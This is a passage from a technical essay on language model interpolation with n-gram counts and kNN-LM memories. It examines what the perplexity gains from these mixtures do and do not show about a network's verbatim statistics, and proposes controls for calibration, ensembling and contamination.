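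### The length of the match

The length of the longest match is known before the next word is predicted, unlike that word's frequency. The weights that Chen, Liu and colleagues fitted for a 5-gram model were generally higher for longer matches.

*Infini-gram* examines much longer matches in the same sample of the Pile's validation text that gave a median effective n of 7. It counts the ∞-gram as agreeing with the text when the model gives the actual token a probability above 0.5. The actual token must then be the model's top prediction. This measure slightly understates how often the top prediction is right, since the actual token can also rank first with a probability of, for example, 0.4.

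| Tokens | Estimate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5-gram | 29% |
| All | ∞-gram | 47% |
| Effective n of 16 or more | ∞-gram | above 75% |
| With a sparse estimate | ∞-gram | 75% |
| With a sparse estimate and effective n of 14 or more | ∞-gram | above 80% |

Both models used counts from the same corpus, so the rise from 29% to 47% comes from using longer matches. Over 90% of the tokens had an effective n of at least 5, so a 5-gram model often discards context that the corpus has evidence for.

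Sparse estimates account for roughly four-fifths or more of the agreement. They cover more than half of the tokens and are right for 75% of them, so agreement on the remaining tokens is below 19%. Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because a sparse estimate always gives some token a probability above 0.5, while an estimate spread over many tokens may not.

Agreement depended little on how many times the longest match occurred in the corpus. This is surprising, because a single occurrence is normally weak evidence about what comes next. One possible reason is that a long exact match probably means both passages come from the same formula, quotation or standard text, so one copy is enough to continue it. Overlap between the corpus and the test documents would have the same effect, and the researchers' filter does not remove all of it.

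Agreement doesn't measure whether the ∞-gram predicts a token better than the network does. If the counts give the correct token a probability of 0.6 and the network gives it 0.9, the ∞-gram agrees with the text, but mixing it in lowers the token's probability. If the counts give it 0.3 and the network gives it 0.01, the ∞-gram doesn't agree, even though its probability is 30 times the network's. Long matches are also common in formulaic text, which the network predicts well too. High agreement at long matches could therefore come with a large gain there or almost none.

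The examples in *Infini-gram* show more about which kinds of token the ∞-gram predicts well. It was often good at completing common phrases, such as "born in", and words that the tokenizer had split, such as "hippopotamus". It also completed names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was not very good at predicting the first token of a name, which the researchers attributed to too little context. Many colleges can follow "educated at", and the words that identify the right one may be a paragraph earlier, but few colleges remain possible once "Tr" has appeared.

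This fits the examples from the One Billion Word Benchmark, where "Winner" and "Administration" both come at the end of a name. It also helps explain why so few of the tokens that the 5-gram model predicted much better were capitalised. Counts predict the end of a name better than its start, and the word after a long name is often an ordinary one such as "from".

The paper's appendix mentions evidence, without figures, that the ∞-gram can greatly outperform Llama-2 70B on tests of factual knowledge such as LAMA. This appears to conflict with the account above, but the two may be compatible because LAMA consists of short statements of fact with a missing word to fill in. The corpus may contain such a statement verbatim, whereas an ordinary document is more likely to word the same fact differently.

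### Tokens to which the network gave little probability

The researchers also grouped the tokens by the probability that Llama-2 gave them. The ∞-gram's agreement with the text rose with that probability, so the two models tend to predict the same tokens well. But the ∞-gram still agreed with the text on more than 20% of the tokens to which Llama-2 gave a very low probability, and agreement was as high as 50% among those with a sparse estimate. The researchers see a "huge potential" for the counts to improve the network.

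These figures are less decisive than they look, because the grouping depends on which token actually followed. Suppose only two tokens can follow each of 1,000 contexts, and the network correctly gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The n-gram estimates, which come from sparse counts, favour the likely token in half of the contexts and the unlikely one in the other half, regardless of which token actually follows.

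The unlikely token will appear about 20 times, and the counts will have favoured it in about ten of those cases. Agreement is therefore 50% among tokens that the network gave a low probability, the same as in the real analysis. But the counts also gave the unlikely token a probability of 1 in about 490 other contexts where it did not appear. The mean ratio is exactly 1, so giving the counts any weight would not lower the expected loss.

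A fairer test would group positions in the text by the probability the network gave to the token ranked most likely by the n-gram counts, whether or not that token came next. If the network gives these tokens an average probability of 2% but they come next 10% of the time, its probabilities for them are too low. The perplexity gains in *Infini-gram*, unlike the agreement figures alone, show that networks make such errors on real text, at least for the networks and documents in those experiments.

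### Choosing the winner afterwards

The extreme case of this selection is the oracle weight, which always uses whichever model gave the actual token more probability. Researchers sometimes report the resulting perplexity as the lowest that any choice of weights could achieve.

The trouble is that choosing afterwards flatters any pair of models. Suppose two models each give the actual token a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, independently of each other. Each has a perplexity of 1/√(0.8 × 0.2) = 2.5. At least one of them gives 0.8 on three tokens out of four, so the oracle perplexity is

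$$\exp\big(-0.75\ln 0.8 - 0.25\ln 0.2\big) \approx 1.77$$

An equal mixture reaches only 2.24. Neither model is better on any identifiable kind of token, so a context-dependent weight has no pattern to learn, and the remaining gap from 2.24 to 1.77 cannot be closed.

Even a model with no information lowers an oracle score, which makes the model look useful. If a network correctly gives the two sides of a fair coin 0.5 each, its perplexity is 2, and no valid model can do better in the long run. If a second model gives 0.6 to a randomly chosen side on each toss and 0.4 to the other, the oracle will use 0.6 for half of the tosses and 0.5 for the rest, for a perplexity of about 1.83.

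Xu and colleagues mixed a transformer with each of several other models, all built from the same training text, and reported the oracle score for each pairing. The transformer had 268 million parameters and a perplexity of 21.75 on WikiText-103. Two of the other models are similarity-based memories that store vectors from the transformer. One stores the vector from the last attention layer, and the other stores the final vector, which the transformer uses to make its own predictions.

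| Partner | Partner's perplexity alone | Mixture | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of attention vectors | infinite | 19.10 | 14.08 |
| Same transformer design, different random seed | 21.57 | 18.94 | 14.98 |
| Retrained output layer, using the final vector | 20.92 | 20.69 | 18.77 |
| Memory of final vectors | infinite | 21.10 | 16.25 |
| Transformer trained until it memorised the text | 1,702.81 | 21.73 | 17.76 |

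An oracle score far below the transformer's does not by itself show a large untapped gain, because it can occur even when neither model has a source of information that the other lacks. The second row pairs two transformers that differ only in their random starting points, and their oracle score is 31% below the first transformer's. In the first row, which pairs the transformer with the memory, the oracle score is 35% below the transformer's, while mixing the two lowered perplexity by 12%.

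The other rows show that the oracle score does not rank partners reliably. The memory of final vectors has a much better oracle score than the retrained output layer, 16.25 against 18.77, but produces the worse mixture. The gap is most extreme for the transformer that had memorised the text, which has an oracle gain of 0.202 nats but gains less than 0.001 when mixed in at the best fixed weight. Xu and colleagues suggest that it memorised some rare contexts that were useful on the test text but made predictions too much worse elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but a very overconfident model will also sometimes give the actual token a high probability by luck, and an oracle keeps only those cases.

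An oracle score is a lower limit, often a very loose one, on the perplexity that choosing between the two models could reach. Setting a weight for each context group on one text and measuring the gain on another gives a more useful estimate. Bakhtin and colleagues thought it fairly easy to predict when the 5-gram model would do better, but their small gating network gained at most 0.038 nats over a fixed weight.

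Xu and colleagues also compared the win rates of two versions of the same memory. This avoids much of this bias, because selecting winners afterwards inflates both rates, so the difference between them is more reliable than either rate alone. One version used the usual approximate search for similar contexts, which to the researchers' surprise gave lower perplexity than the other version's exact search. For each word that occurred at least ten times in the evaluation text, they counted how often each version gave it a higher probability than the transformer did. Approximate search did better on longer words and on words that appear next to many different neighbours. Exact search did better on words such as "Francisco" and "Jersey", which nearly always follow the same word.

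### When the mixture writes

When a mixture scores text, the context is always text that a person wrote, so one bad prediction has no effect on the next. During generation, each token the mixture produces becomes part of the context for the rest.

*Infini-gram* warns that mixing the two models might not help with open-ended writing and could even harm it. In preliminary experiments, the ∞-gram sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the neural network digress. The paper concludes that the combined model was not ready to replace a neural one.

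Sampling a token from a linear mixture is the same as picking the n-gram model with probability λ, or the neural model otherwise, and sampling from the one picked. With λ = 0.1, a passage of 100 tokens will contain about ten from the n-gram model, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 38,000. Most of these tokens may be suitable. But while a wrong prediction by the n-gram model raises the loss on a token by at most 0.105 nats in a perplexity test, it can put an unrelated word into a generated sentence.

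The ∞-gram can also prolong a digression. If it supplies a token after the longest match, the match followed by that token must occur somewhere in the corpus, so the next match is one token longer. The match soon tends to fit only a single passage. From then on the estimates are sparse, and the counts favour copying that passage whether or not it suits the subject. A system that gives sparse estimates extra weight, as infini-gram's does if its tuning favours them, would strengthen the effect. This follows from how the model works, but the paper does not test whether it causes the digressions.

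*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* studied the question systematically for similarity-based memories. Perplexity fell, but editors preferred the plain network's continuation 51% of the time. Automatic measures such as MAUVE, which estimates how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, showed no matching improvement either. The human comparison was small, with three editors judging 45 pairs. Even if all 135 judgements were independent, the true preference could lie anywhere between about 43% and 59%. This range rules out a large benefit to readers but not a modest effect in either direction.

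The study also found that the entropy of the memory's predictions rose faster than that of the network's predictions as a generated passage grew longer. The memory's stored contexts came from human writing, which the generated text probably resembles less as it continues. A memory weight chosen on human text may therefore be too high for generation, especially late in a passage. An ∞-gram might behave differently, because copying a long phrase from the corpus makes its next estimate more certain.

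A related analysis in *Infini-gram* used n-gram counts only to examine text that neural networks had written without them. The researchers gave each network the first 50 tokens of a document and compared its continuation with the ∞-gram's predictions from the Pile. The method of choosing tokens had a large effect on the length of matches with the corpus. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produced longer matches than human writing does. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from a small set of the most probable tokens, came closest to the human pattern.

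Larger networks produced slightly longer matches and agreed with the counts more often. GPT-Neo and GPT-J agreed more often than Llama-2, probably because they were trained on the Pile. These networks therefore reproduce many of the corpus's exact sequences without a count table, though how often depends on both the decoding method and what they have learned.

Under greedy decoding, agreement also rose and fell sharply as matches grew longer. For the smallest Llama-2, it dropped at effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32, a pattern too regular to be chance. The researchers suspect the positional embeddings, which represent token order in a transformer, but they did not test this. Human text and randomly sampled text showed no such drops, so a perplexity test on held-out documents would not reveal the pattern.

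## What a gain shows about the network

A reliable gain on new text shows that some of the network's probabilities are wrong in a way that the n-gram counts help correct. The gain alone doesn't show that the network lacks verbatim statistics, meaning how often each token follows an exact sequence of tokens in a corpus, because there are four other possible explanations, each with its own control. The counts may come from text on which the network never trained, or from near-copies of the test documents. The network may be miscalibrated, so that tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.9 come next much more or less than 90% of the time. Or mixing may help only because any two decent models make partly different errors, which averaging reduces.

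### A gain from a model with no statistics

Suppose only two tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an overconfident network gives them 0.99 and 0.01. We interpolate the network with the uniform distribution, which gives each token 0.5 and contains no information about any text.

| Distribution | Likely token | Unlikely token | Expected loss, in nats | Perplexity |
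|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| Network | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 1.60 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| Mixture at λ ≈ 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.38 |

The mixture gives the likely token its true probability when 0.99 − 0.49λ = 0.9, so λ is about 0.18. Mixing raises the loss on the likely token from 0.01 to 0.11 nats but lowers it on the unlikely one from 4.61 to 2.30. Overall, perplexity falls by about 13%, compared with 9.7% when counts from the Pile were added to Llama-2 70B.

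The control is to rescale the network's confidence before mixing. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the total:

$$P_\tau(w \mid c) = \frac{P_{\text{neural}}(w \mid c)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_x P_{\text{neural}}(x \mid c)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is a single number fitted on the tuning text. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and here a temperature of about 2.1 turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.9 and 0.1. After this adjustment, mixing in the uniform distribution no longer helps, so its best weight is zero.

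With a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform distribution is too weak a comparison. It gives each token a probability of 0.00002, so it can help only on tokens to which the network gives even less. A flattened copy of the network's distribution is a better comparison. Xu and colleagues tried something close to this while testing another idea. They kept only the transformer's most probable tokens, between 32 and 1,024 of them, varied the temperature, and mixed the result back into the transformer. This did not help, so their transformer probably had little general miscalibration for a mixture to correct.

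A single temperature cannot correct a network that is overconfident in some contexts and accurate in others. Suppose a network always assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to two outcomes, but the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 in half of the contexts and 0.9 and 0.1 in the rest. The best single temperature changes the predictions to 0.945 and 0.055 everywhere and gains 0.050 nats. A partner model that distinguishes the two kinds of context could gain another 0.022 nats, even without using counts of which words followed which. The length of the longest match in the corpus might be enough to distinguish them.

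In the simplified case used earlier to explain the ∞-gram's weights, the network gave a token a probability of 0.6, the token came next 75% of the time, and adding sparse estimates gained 0.05 nats. If the network already ranked that token first, fitting a separate temperature for contexts with a sparse estimate could give much the same gain without using the estimate itself. A strict control therefore fits one temperature for each range of match lengths.

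### A memory of similar contexts

The most thorough attempts to explain a mixture's gain concern kNN-LM, introduced by Khandelwal and colleagues, which combines a network with a similarity-based memory. It is named after the *k* nearest neighbours, the stored contexts whose vectors are closest to that of the new context. Khandelwal and colleagues used *k* = 1,024. The model adds together the weights of neighbours followed by the same token.

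If neighbour *i* lies at squared distance dᵢ and token wᵢ followed it, the memory's distribution is

$$P_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i = w} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}}$$

The context "an expensive party on" might have three neighbours in the memory. "They held a reception on", at distance 1, and "we gave a dinner on", at distance 2, are both followed by "Friday". "The council met on", also at distance 2, is followed by "Tuesday". The memory then gives "Friday" a probability of 0.79 and "Tuesday" 0.21. An n-gram model with the same three sentences could match only the word "on".

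The memory lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, a gain of 0.146 nats, even though it held only the transformer's own training text. To check whether Wikipedia was unusually repetitive, Khandelwal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a corpus of books, where perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89.

### Extra data

When the counts or the memory come from the network's own training text, extra data cannot explain the gain. *Infini-gram*'s contrast between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo suggested that the source of the text makes a large difference, but those networks differ in more than their training text. Khandelwal and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with transformers of nearly the same design.

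| Network trained on | Text in the memory | Test text | Network alone | Mixture | Gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Books | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 | 0.088 |
| Wikipedia, 2.87 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 | 0.532 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 2.87 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 | 0.355 |

The first two rows use the same memory text and test text. The gain is six times as large for the network that had not trained on books, so an experimenter who ignored the training data would greatly overestimate the memory's contribution. Each network supplies its own vectors, so the two memories aren't identical, but that can hardly explain a factor of six.

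The third row is harder to explain by extra data alone, because the small-data network with the large memory did better than a network trained on all 2.87 billion tokens. That network reached a perplexity of 15.17, so ordinary training would have supplied 0.256 of the 0.355-nat gain. Khandelwal and colleagues kept the network's size fixed as they increased its training text, and a larger network might have closed the gap.

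Recent work on retrieval suggests the same conclusion, though it does not use interpolation. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They placed five retrieved passages in the prompt before a question and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. For the larger networks, passages from the network's own training text gave 72–92% of the gain that unseen passages gave. Both sets came from the same web corpus, so the unseen passages may often have repeated facts already in the training text, which would make new text look less valuable than it is.

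Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* that retrieval from training data improved answers to exam, mathematics and factual questions, and that the improvement remained after decontamination. On the exam questions, it was equivalent to using about five times as much training compute. They conclude that current training does not make full use of the information in its data. The results are good evidence for this, but a passage in a prompt supplies facts, wording and context together. We cannot tell from either study how much of the benefit, if any, comes from exact continuation frequencies.

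### Near-copies of the test text

Even when both models are trained on the same corpus, that corpus may contain near-copies of the test text. Khandelwal and colleagues examined cases where the memory did much better than the transformer and found rare patterns, including facts, names and near-duplicate sentences. In one case, the test text describes thousands of people gathering at memorials on Anzac Day "in both nations, as well as Turkey, to", and the next word is "honour". The transformer gave "honour" a probability of 0.025. The training text contained a slightly reworded version of the passage, and the memory gave the word a probability of 0.995. Mixing the two predictions at λ = 0.25 lowers the transformer's loss on that word by 2.4 nats.

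This kind of gain is real, and with a matched corpus it even supports the strong claim for the passage in question, because the transformer had trained on the sentence and did not reproduce it. But the gain comes from a few recycled passages. Text made of new sentences might show no such gain, in which case the result would be little evidence of how well the network has learned ordinary phrases.

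*Infini-gram* filters whole documents, which is a weak control here because an article that shares only the Anzac Day passage with the test text stays in the data. A stricter filter would remove every passage that shares even one 13-token sequence with the test text. This filtering should happen before either model trains, because otherwise the network will have learned from text that is missing from the n-gram counts.

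It is best to measure the gain at several filter thresholds, because a stricter filter also removes standard text that new documents will reuse. If the gain falls sharply as soon as the filter removes passages instead of documents, copying produced most of it. A second check is to test on text written after the corpus closed, where much of the gain can disappear. With simple interpolation, *Infini-gram*'s gain on newer Wikipedia articles was at most 6%.

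### A second network as the partner

Two models can improve each other even if neither has any information that the other lacks. For example, if the true probabilities of two tokens are 0.6 and 0.4, one network might assign them 0.8 and 0.2, and another, trained on the same text from a different random start, might assign them 0.4 and 0.6. The average of their predictions matches the true probabilities, and its expected log loss is 0.105 nats lower than the first network's and 0.081 nats lower than the second's.

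The natural control for any model interpolated with the network is therefore a second network of equal quality. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, adding a second transformer lowered perplexity to 18.94, and adding a memory of the entire training text lowered it to 19.10. Judging by these figures alone, the memory provides no gain beyond what training a second network would provide.

They then compared larger groups, some made up only of networks and others with the memory in place of one network. With four models in each, the group with the memory still had a considerable advantage. This makes sense if networks share some errors. Averaging networks removes the errors that depend on the random start, so another network soon has little left to correct. A different kind of model can still correct the errors the networks share. Xu and colleagues therefore list ensembling among the explanations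 that are probably wrong, although it clearly accounts for part of the gain from a single mixture.

The older results with 5-gram models show the same pattern. Adding the 5-gram to an average of more than 20 recurrent networks still gained 0.067 nats, about two-fifths of its gain with one network. This remaining gain is much better evidence than the full gain that the networks lack something the 5-gram has, because networks trained on the same text are likely to miss the same rare phrases. But it could still have causes other than missing verbatim statistics. The networks might all share a miscalibration, for instance, and the average needs a fitted temperature before the 5-gram is added.

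### Memorising the training text

Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer without dropout, and its parameters held the training text. Interpolating it with the original transformer helped even less than interpolating short n-grams did. This counts against the idea that the original gains from a store of its training text because its own parameters do not hold that text, since a network that does hold it should then help too. Alone, the network trained without dropout had a validation perplexity of 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original.

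| Added model, from the same training text | Mixture perplexity | Gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that memorised the text | about 17.9 | 0.006 |
| Short n-gram models | about 17.8 | 0.011 |
| Memory of similar contexts | 16.06 | 0.112 |

The experiment rules out limited capacity as an explanation. A transformer of this size can memorise all 103 million tokens, and the ordinary one failed to memorise them because dropout pushed it towards solutions that generalise to new text.

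It also distinguishes storing the text from being able to use it. Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that memorising every training example makes the network worse at identifying similar contexts. The ordinary transformer identifies them well but has not memorised the examples. kNN-LM uses the ordinary transformer's vectors and stores the examples outside the network, so it has both.

Xu and colleagues trained their original transformer for another 92 passes without dropout so that it would memorise its training text. Adding this memorising model to the mixture also brought almost no gain. After 129 extra passes, the model predicted new text even worse, but the mixture performed the same.

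These results count against a simple reading of the strong claim. The ordinary transformer lacked verbatim knowledge that the second network had, and supplying it brought almost no gain. This calls for some caution, because a network that has reduced its training loss to zero is very overconfident on new text, and softening its predictions before mixing might have helped somewhat. Such a network has also learned what follows each long training context, whereas a count table records how often "Friday" follows "party on" over the whole corpus.

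### How much of the gain needs stored text

The memory resembles the network's output layer. The output layer holds one vector for each vocabulary entry and scores the entry by how well that vector fits the context. The memory also scores tokens by comparing vectors, but it holds one for every token of the training text, about 5,000 times as many. Xu and colleagues used this similarity to replace the memory's parts one at a time.

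In their main test, they replaced the stored text with an ordinary output layer, with one vector per vocabulary entry, and trained only that layer. Like the memory, it received the vector from the last attention layer, whereas the transformer's own output layer receives a vector that has passed through one more stage. Alone, the new layer had a perplexity of 22.58, worse than the transformer's 21.75, but mixing the two lowered perplexity to 20.35. They calculate that this recovers about 55% of the memory's gain (about half when measured in nats).

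Roughly half the benefit of storing 150 million contexts thus came from having one network predict twice, from two different internal vectors. The choice of vector also mattered in the original experiments, where Khandelwal and colleagues reached a perplexity of 16.06 with a vector from inside the last layer but only 17.07 with the transformer's final output.

Giving the new layer more vectors per entry, up to nine, brought no further improvement, but the real memory kept improving as it grew from 5% of the training text to all of it. Some of the remaining gain therefore seems to depend on stored examples, which nothing Xu and colleagues trained in their place could match.

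The surprising advantage of approximate search comes from approximating both the choice of neighbours and their distances. Computing both exactly raised the mixture's perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74. Xu and colleagues suggest that the approximation keeps the memory from overfitting, as smoothing does for n-gram counts.

Part of this difference came from temperature. The memory's distribution has its own temperature, which sets how strongly it favours the closest neighbours, and the usual value of 1 happened to suit the approximate distances. With the best temperature for each version, exact distances did better than approximate ones over the full memory, as Khandelwal and colleagues had found, but approximate neighbours kept a small advantage over exact ones. In some settings, tuning the temperature lowered perplexity by as much as 3.7%. Because this temperature applies only to the memory,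 tuning it does not test whether the network itself is calibrated.

Xu and colleagues also tried to measure separately how much the memory helps by choosing candidate tokens. They kept the tokens that the search retrieved, but ignored the distances and used the transformer's own scores instead. This lowered perplexity by at most 0.5, so knowing which tokens are possible helps, but most of the gain comes from something else.

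*MLP Memory* (2025) describes a compact network that takes a vector from the main network and learns to imitate the distribution the memory would have returned. The program mixes the outputs of the two networks in the usual way and stores no text at prediction time. If this imitation can replace the memory, the useful part of a memory can also be stored in parameters, so a gain from a memory does not show that the knowledge must stay outside the network.

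### From similar contexts to exact counts

The percentages in these experiments do not apply to n-gram models. An n-gram model does not use the network's vectors, so none of its gain can come from using them a second time. An equivalent test for a 5-gram would replace it with a small network that reads only the last four tokens and trains on the same corpus. If that network helped as much as the 5-gram did, the gain would not depend on exact frequencies.

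Exact matching also misses much of what the memory finds. In the Anzac Day example, the two versions of the passage agree for long stretches, but just before "honour" one has "as well as Turkey, to" and the other has "and indeed in Turkey, to". A search for the longest exact suffix therefore matches only "Turkey, to" in this copy. Another of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples ends in "the PopMart Tour of 1997–", where the training text has "PopMart Tour (1997–". The memory found the right passage and gave "1998" a probability of 0.959. The exact match covers only "1997–", which many other years can follow.

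Long exact matches are far more common in the corpora that *Infini-gram* searched than in WikiText-103, so exact counts may be more useful in those corpora.

The reasoning behind the controls does carry over. Xu and colleagues found that about half the gain from the memory remained after they removed the training text, so storing that text, the seemingly obvious explanation, does not account for the whole gain. Nobody has published an equally careful analysis of a gain from ∞-gram counts, so the share of that gain that depends on verbatim statistics is unknown, and it would be unwise to assume that all of it does.

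### When mixing brings no gain

If the best weight on the counts is zero, the counts don't improve prediction on that kind of text, but this doesn't show that the network stores them either. Suppose a repeated newsletter has raised the frequency of "Friday" after "party on" to 0.7 in the corpus, while the true figure in new text is 0.5. A network that gives "Friday" a probability of 0.5 cannot gain from the counts, and it predicts new text better than it would if it reproduced the corpus frequency.

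The memorising transformers are a real example of this. They memorised the training text almost perfectly and the original transformers did not, but the gain from interpolation was close to zero.

A null result also applies only to the particular model mixed in. Anyone who had tried only short n-grams on WikiText-103 might have concluded that the transformer had learned everything useful from its training data.

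Whether a gain shrinks as networks grow can depend on the measure. When Xu and colleagues added the memory to pretrained networks of increasing size, its gain on WikiText-103 fell from 0.207 nats for an 82-million-parameter GPT-2 to 0.079 for one with 774 million. In the retrieval experiments of Singh and colleagues, passages also raised the probability of the correct answer less for large networks than for small ones, but they generally improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for large ones. The decline in nats is therefore not enough to conclude that the text would stop helping a large enough network.

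When the n-gram model is a cache, which counts only the text already scored, the network may also compute a similar mixture itself. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which each token depended on the previous two. The rules changed with every sequence, so a network could infer them only from that sequence.

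The trained networks solved the task with a circuit called an induction head. Its first layer copies the two preceding tokens to each position. The second layer compares these tokens with the current context and takes a weighted average of the tokens that followed earlier contexts. Each matching token multiplies a context's weight by e^β. With β = 2, a context that matches on both tokens has a weight of 54.6, one that matches on a single token has 7.4, and one that matches on neither has 1. If the only earlier contexts were one full match followed by A and three single-token matches followed by B, A would get a probability of 0.71. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this amounts to interpolating counts from longer and shorter contexts, with weights that adapt to the sequence. With a very large β, only the full matches affect the prediction, as in plain counting.

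This fits the small gains from adding caches to transformers. Every count in the experiment came from the current sequence, so it is not evidence that networks keep such counts for their training corpus. The networks were also tiny, and language has dependencies that are less regular and span far more than two tokens.

### A test of the strong claim

An experiment that could support the strong claim has to apply the controls together, because the explanations overlap. A second network, for example, also softens overconfident predictions, so separate tests of calibration and averaging would credit both with the same part of the gain. The following design would deal with that:

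1. Remove every passage that overlaps with the test text from an open corpus. Train several networks on what is left, from different random starts, and take the counts from exactly the same text.
2. Average the networks, and fit a temperature for each range of match lengths on separate tuning text. This calibrated average is the baseline.
3. Mix in the counts and measure the gain on the test text. Measure the gain from one more network in the same way.
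4. Compare the networks' output directly with the corpus frequencies, and check whether the gain comes from the contexts where they disagree.

A gain in the third step that clearly exceeds the gain from another network would show that the counts supply something that more training runs on the same text do not. The fourth step has to show that this something is the frequencies themselves. For a sequence *s* that occurs at M places in held-out text, with full contexts c₁ to c_M, the comparison is between

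$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P_{\text{neural}}(w \mid c_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C(s\,w)}{C(s)}$$

The average on the left matters because the network's predictions depend on more context than *s*. The network may correctly give "Friday" a probability of 0.9 after "party on" in an email about an office and 0.1 in a report about an election, and its average can still match a corpus frequency of 0.5. Feeding it only the words "party on" would be a poor substitute for averaging, since it might treat them as the start of a document.

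Rare sequences are useless for this purpose. After a context that occurs once, the corpus frequency of the next token is 1, and a good network should assign that token a lower probability. For a context with 1,000 independent occurrences, a frequency of 0.5 has a standard error of only about 0.016, so a network that averages 0.4 over a similar number of held-out occurrences differs from the corpus by more than chance would explain. Copies of the same document are not independent, which is another reason to remove duplicates first.

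Even a clear mismatch shows only that the network's output does not reflect the statistics, which may still be present in its internal vectors. An accidental result in Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests this possibility. When they retrained the output layer on the transformer's usual final vector, keeping everything before it fixed, perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.92 without stored text or a second model. If the proposed test finds a mismatch, one could retrain the output layer in the same way. The new layer could learn some frequencies by itself, so it should train on one part of the corpus, and the comparison should use sequences that occur only in the other part. If the mismatch disappears on those sequences, the network had learned the statistics but its output did not reflect them. If the mismatch persists, even with longer prompts from the same passages, the most likely explanation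 is that the network never learned them.
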